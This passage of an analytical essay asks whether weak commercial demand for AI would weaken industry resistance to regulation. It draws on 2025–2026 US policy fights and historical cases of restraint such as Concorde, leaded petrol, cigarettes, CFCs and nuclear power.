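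The first attempt failed before Leading the Future existed, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the later ones has produced a statute. The most promising bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable law in place, which should include ordinary negligence suits. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants any stricter state laws to survive as well, which would make the bill a minimum standard rather than a limit on what states can require.

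The industry's clearest success was in Colorado, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. A company with poor sales could have used the same tactic, because a lawsuit costs far less than an election campaign and the Justice Department paid its own legal costs.

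The industry has also gained time. The new Congress is keener on AI rules, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Companies that want few federal limits benefit nearly as much from a deadlocked Congress as from a friendly one, except that deadlock leaves the states free to act.

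### China and national security

Some resistance to restraint doesn't depend on sales. Leading the Future's leaders describe fast development and light regulation as crucial to the race against China. The argument is that if the United States limits its AI companies and China doesn't, China will gain a military and economic lead it may never lose. This argument depends on how capable the models are, so a government that believed it might pay for AI that nobody else wanted to buy.

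Opponents of the argument have two good replies. First, a country gains little from being first to build a system it can't control, so serious misalignment would weaken the military case as well as the commercial one, if officials could see it. Second, the race is as much a reason to seek an agreement with China as to speed up development. An agreement would be hard to verify, though, and each side would worry that the other was cheating.

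Concern about China can also lead a government to restrain its own companies. In April 2025, the US government required Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to get a licence before selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and contracts it could no longer use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met President Trump. In July, Nvidia said the government would grant the licences. In August, Trump confirmed a deal for the government to take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

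Nvidia was already one of the most valuable companies in the world, but its wealth didn't prevent the restriction. Still, its importance to the economy probably helped Huang get a hearing, and the government could ask for a share only because the chips sold so well. A smaller company with the same complaint might have waited much longer.

### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

Investors valued Anthropic at almost a trillion dollars when, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed creating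 one.

An administration that had spent months attacking state AI laws as too burdensome used powers it already had to stop one of the world's most successful companies from selling its best products. There had been no election or fall in sales beforehand. This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that governments can restrain AI only when the industry is poor.

Anthropic may have been an unusually easy target. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was also funding a campaign for stronger regulation while the president's allies wanted less. A company on better terms with the White House might have received only a private request, as OpenAI did.

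The restriction was also short, and high sales may have helped to end it, although they hadn't prevented it. Every day without the models cost Anthropic sales and inconvenienced its customers, so both had reason to press for the models' return. If hardly anyone had been using them, the government could have kept them off the market for longer with fewer complaints.

### Would lower revenue have changed any of this?

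Moderately lower revenue would probably have made little difference to the elections. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million unspent when they ended, and nearly all of its money came from four rich people. Another $20 million might have bought more advertisements in places like South Carolina, where voters had already turned against the industry.

Lower revenue would have mattered more to the White House. Rouhandeh notes that the administration has staked its economic programme on AI, and it was behind most of the attempts to override state laws after July 2025. If AI companies had been laying people off and abandoning data centres, the president would have had less growth to protect. He might have lost interest in fighting the states, or he might have blamed their laws for the slump and fought harder. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's theory predicts that the companies themselves would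 have fought harder.

A collapse in investors' expectations would weaken the AI lobby most. It would shrink the fortunes behind Leading the Future and stop much of the construction that makes governments dependent on AI. But poor sales would have to last long enough to convince investors that the next model wouldn't sell either. During that time, companies with cash reserves could keep lobbying and training more dangerous models.

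The same collapse would also hurt the campaign for restraint. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in a year when its sales were growing rapidly, and some of the network's other money came from employees of AI companies. Olson's collective action problem is worse for supporters of restraint, because the benefits of preventing a catastrophe are spread across everyone alive. If the few companies and rich employees who pay for safety campaigns lost their money, the public would have to organise without their funding.

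## What happened when past technologies were profitable, or were not

Six other dangerous products that governments have dealt with give a rough test of whether weak sales lead to weak resistance to limits, and then to restraint. Supersonic airliners and biological weapons were of doubtful use to their potential buyers. Leaded petrol and cigarettes were very profitable. CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, went from a good business to a poor one during the debate over them. Nuclear power thrived in some countries and failed in others.

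### An airliner that needed public money

In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used military jets to make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City to find out whether people would tolerate them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). Although few harms are easier to notice, Boeing went on to design a supersonic airliner, the 2707, mostly at the government's expense, and airlines reserved more than 100.

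The American supersonic transport (SST) project survived technical setbacks and unfavourable official reviews under three presidents. *Advice and Dissent*, Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book about scientists as political advisers, says the project ended because much of the public came to believe that taxpayers were buying a white elephant that would also be a nuisance. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted against further funding by 215 to 204, and the Senate by 51 to 46. *Senate Defeats SST*, a contemporary report in the Harvard Crimson, says the administration, the unions and the industry had all pressed for the money. Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, according to HistoryLink.

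This is the best example supporting the idea that a commercially weak product has a weak lobby, but if three senators had changed sides, the Senate would have kept funding the project. Opponents also had an unusually easy task, because Congress could stop the aircraft by not paying for it. Private investors pay for most AI development, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to ban it.

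Britain and France kept paying for Concorde, although its economics were no better. It burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. Most airlines dropped their options to buy it, and only Air France and British Airways flew it commercially, with seven aircraft each. Heritage Concorde suggests they did so largely because their own countries had built it. British ministers had wanted to cancel the project, but they had committed to building it with France. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, so governments can keep a product going for decades with almost no buyers if they care about prestige or have made commitments to each other.

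### A weapon that generals could do without

Biological weapons never had a market, so their value depended on how useful armies thought they were. Germs act slowly, and a change in the wind can carry them back to the army that released them. President Nixon gave up the American programme in November 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed on a convention that bans developing or possessing them. No company stood to lose much. The United States still had nuclear weapons, and it had a reason to want a ban, since germs could have given poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale.

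Biological weapons had some military potential. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread germs across very large areas. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning the weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The convention had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme earlier.

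AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the Soviet programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. The Americans and the Soviets had access to much the same science but reached opposite conclusions about whether the weapons were worth having. A country that doubts a technology's value may give it up easily, but its decision doesn't bind a rival that thinks differently and can hide its work.

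### Two profitable products

Petrol companies began adding a lead compound to fuel in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. The following year, workers making the additive in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its manufacturer suspended sales. A committee of experts found no good reason to ban it if workers handled it properly, but recommended further study in case wider use brought new dangers. Sales resumed in 1926, and industry-funded scientists did most of the research for the next 40 years.

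The manufacturer had fixed the failure that people could see. Workers stopped dying in large numbers, while small amounts of lead from exhaust fumes built up in everybody's blood. The early disaster led to real restraint, but only for about a year, and the inquiry that ended the restraint made the product look safer than it was.

Much of the pressure against leaded petrol eventually came from car makers, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they needed to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. General Motors, which had helped launch leaded petrol but had since sold its share of the business, called for unleaded fuel in 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the first federal rules for cutting the lead in petrol in 1973, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

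Cigarettes hurt the people who bought them, but usually decades later. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 American tobacco companies published a joint statement in more than 400 newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised to fund research. They also sold filtered cigarettes, which many smokers thought were safer. Like buyers of other credence goods, smokers couldn't judge the danger for themselves.

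Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets from 1966, but the same law stopped states from requiring stronger warnings. The AI companies that want a light federal standard to override state laws are asking for something similar. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from American television and radio in 1971. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in the early 2020s, but no federal law has banned cigarettes.

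Both industries delayed restraint for a very long time, and their profits surely helped. It also helped that the damage was slow and hard to trace to any one purchase. An equally profitable industry whose product killed people within a day might have been restrained much sooner.

### A company that changed sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont, an American chemical company, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity for making CFCs, which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, clean electronics and propel aerosol sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company's position on the chemicals changed. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Customers could not have noticed any such damage themselves. DuPont helped to pay for research, asked Congress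 to wait two or three years, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

Consumer companies began giving up CFCs before Congress acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using them in its sprays, and others followed. Their customers gave up very little, since a pump or another gas could do the same job. So buyers don't always ignore a danger that falls mainly on other people. The client in Katja Grace's example does ignore one when hiring a cheap AI lawyer, but that client would have to give up $9,900 to avoid adding to the danger, far more than deodorant buyers gave up by switching products.

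Low profits did not make the American CFC industry easy to restrain. After the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, producers had more factories than they needed, and the price of CFCs, after inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. In 1980 the EPA proposed limiting the remaining uses. DuPont helped to organise an alliance of producers and users against the plan, and the plan never took effect.

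Maxwell and Briscoe think the alliance was hardly necessary. New estimates of ozone loss were lower, the Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of most spray cans. Meanwhile, DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. For about five years, CFCs were a poor business and a known danger but faced almost no new restraint.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the public took notice again. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for worldwide limits on CFCs. It said that substitutes could be on sale in large volumes within about five years, but that neither the market nor government policy had given anyone a reason to develop them. Substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal.

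A limit could therefore create a market that didn't yet exist. Suppose a company earns O a year from its old product and would earn S from a substitute, but only after a ban on the old one. If q is the chance that it can make the substitute work, it gains from the ban when

qS > O

In an invented example, an old product earns $20 million a year and its substitute would earn $100 million. A company with an even chance of succeeding with the substitute expects $50 million from it, so it should support a ban on the old product. If the old product earned $200 million, the company would oppose the ban even if it were certain to succeed with the substitute. DuPont's low profits on CFCs made restraint easier only once the company could expect a good chance of large profits from substitutes.

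Users of CFCs had less reason to resist limits than the price difference suggests. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a tenfold price rise would add $18, or less than 4%. There were also fewer than six major producers, and each could hope for a share of the more profitable trade. European producers suspected DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough, but they eventually accepted limits too.

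In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still didn't want to go much further. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman told senators that the science didn't call for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, after a scientific panel had reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It said science was the only reason. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in fact committed to substitutes in 1986. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995.

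People disagree about how far along the substitutes were. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont patented a way to make a leading substitute in 1980, and argues that such advances made the treaty possible. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes and comparing them with patents on other industrial chemicals. There were few patents on substitutes before 1987, and the number wasn't rising. The treaty then increased it by about 400%, or 135% by a more cautious method. The increase was gradual, so companies probably hadn't been hiding finished inventions.

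The two accounts are compatible. Chemists knew which molecules to try, but still had to do most of the work of testing them and adapting equipment. Governments didn't have to wait for a finished substitute, although it helped a great deal that DuPont could estimate how long one would take.

### When limits cause the weak sales

An industry can also be weak because of earlier restraints. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how this may have happened to nuclear power in the United States. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those from the 1960s. The case study attributes this mainly to safety rules that kept getting stricter, sometimes while a plant was half built.

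It draws heavily on critics of those rules, and the industry had other problems in the same years. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made any large project expensive. Orders had already collapsed by the time the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979, so the accident can't have caused the original collapse.

Limits can go on hurting sales long after governments impose them. Manufacturers usually get cheaper as they gain experience, and a common pattern is for costs to fall by a fixed fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is r, then after d doublings

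cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

With a 20% saving per doubling, three doublings would cut the cost of a plant by almost half. If public opposition stops construction after one doubling, the cost falls by only 20%. The plants then look like a bad investment, and an observer might conclude that the industry failed because of poor economics, even though the opposition caused much of the problem.

Supersonic flight raises the same difficulty. The FAA banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land in 1973, two years after Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner, so the ban alone can't explain that airliner's failure. But the agency had proposed the ban in 1970, and airlines deciding whether to buy Concorde knew that the plane might soon be useless between New York and Los Angeles. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*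 argues that the ban later ruined the market for supersonic business jets, which would do 75% of their flying over land. Boom has an interest in blaming the ban because it wants to sell supersonic aircraft, but its argument is reasonable.

The ban has lasted more than 50 years, and for most of that time almost nobody had a supersonic airliner to sell. In 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise standard, citing better technology and growing commercial interest. It hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027. This history fits the claim that a limit is easier to keep when no strong industry opposes it. However, pilots can now fly in ways that stop the boom from reaching the ground, so people also need less protection from it.

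Nuclear power also shows that frightened voters and politicians can restrain a useful technology, even at considerable expense. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2011, when the Fukushima accident in Japan led the German government to abandon them. Japan has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing about half of Germany's plants led to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs.

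France came to rely on nuclear power for about 70% of its electricity. It had little oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis its government announced a plan to expand nuclear power without a debate in parliament. French protesters achieved much less than German ones. A government can protect a product that a neighbouring country restrains if it thinks it needs the product badly enough.

### How far the six cases can be trusted

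The following table shows how long restraint took, counting from an early and serious warning.

| Technology | Value to its makers or users | How visible the harm was | Warning | Main limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners (US) | Low | Obvious | 1964 noise tests | 1973 ban over land | 9 |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Obvious if anyone used them | 1925 ban on use | 1972 ban on possession | 47 |
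| Leaded petrol (US) | High | Hidden, except in factories | 1924 deaths | 1973 rules on lead content | 49 |
| Cigarettes (US) | High | Delayed | 1950 studies | 1971 ban on broadcast advertising | 21 |
| CFCs | High, then low | Hidden until 1985 | 1974 theory | 1987 treaty | 13 |
| Nuclear power (Italy) | Fairly high | Obvious after an accident | 1986 disaster | 1987 referendum | 1 |

Technologies of low value weren't reliably restrained quickly. How visible the harm was seems to matter at least as much, since people acted fastest on sonic booms and a burning reactor. But the length of each delay depends on which dates one chooses. Starting the count for biological weapons in the late 1960s, when American opposition to them became intense, would shorten it from 47 years to about five. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of profits from everything else that differed between them.

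AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks systematically for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Of the six cases here, nuclear power clearly qualifies and CFCs may. Cigarettes don't, because the companies never held back, and neither does the American supersonic airliner, which offered too little profit to be much of a temptation.

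The project's other completed studies cover deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines and cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Cooling the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. This shows less restraint than the size of the benefits suggests, because no company could have charged the whole world for them. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who could profit the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so they have much more to lose from restraint.

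Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has a much longer list of about 160 possible cases, though he acknowledges that many still need proper investigation. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This is a serious problem for any claim that useless technologies are easy to restrain, because the claim will seem true whether or not it is if people call technologies useless partly because they were abandoned.

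The opposite mistake is possible too. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the poor range of early batteries could explain much the same outcome. A false belief in a limit can also suppress a technology. In another of Maas's examples, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

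### What carries over to AI

Some features of these cases make restraint of AI look more likely. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, just as only a few made most of the world's CFCs, so a government has fewer companies to supervise or persuade. Public fear can also lead people to abandon a useful product. Maas wrote in 2022 that the public disliked AI less than it had disliked many abandoned technologies, but American opposition to data centres suggests that this is changing.

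He also mentions conditions that AI clearly lacks. States have often dropped projects that needed many years of work before they produced anything useful, but AI companies can sell each model while they build the next one. Many of the abandoned technologies were also each controlled by a single institution that could cancel them on its own.

AI may also be harder to monitor. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Missing a dangerous model could also be worse than missing a reactor. Twice as many reactors produce roughly twice as much nuclear waste, so stopping most reactors prevents most of the waste. If one powerful AI system could threaten the whole world, stopping nine developers out of ten might not be enough.

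Poor sales slowed nuclear power because engineers learned to build better reactors by building them for customers. Poor sales would not necessarily slow AI development, because developers can keep improving systems that they never release.

The biggest difference is that AI companies lack a substitute. DuPont had a safer product that it could sell to the same customers. An AI company would need an aligned system that did the same work, and if alignment is hard, nobody knows how to build one. In the earlier formula, poor sales make O small, but hard alignment also makes q small. If an AI company earned $20 million a year from unreliable models and had a 5% chance of replacing them with aligned ones worth $100 million, it would expect only $5 million from a ban and would still oppose it. A company would welcome strict alignment rules if it expected to meet them before its rivals did.

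Narrow tools of the kind Anthony Aguirre recommends might be a partial substitute. But investors have put in money hoping that AI will replace a large part of human work, and narrow tools would have to earn a great deal to make up for losing that prospect.

Dugoua's findings are some reason to hope that a limit could lead to a substitute. The Montreal targets were modest at first, but they gave companies a reason to do research, which made further cuts cheaper and allowed governments to agree on stricter targets. Governments could try the same with AI by requiring a little more evidence of alignment each year. Companies would then have a strong reason to work on alignment if it is merely expensive. But if nobody can achieve it, the requirements would eventually become a ban, and companies that had supported the early steps would have a strong reason to fight the later ones.
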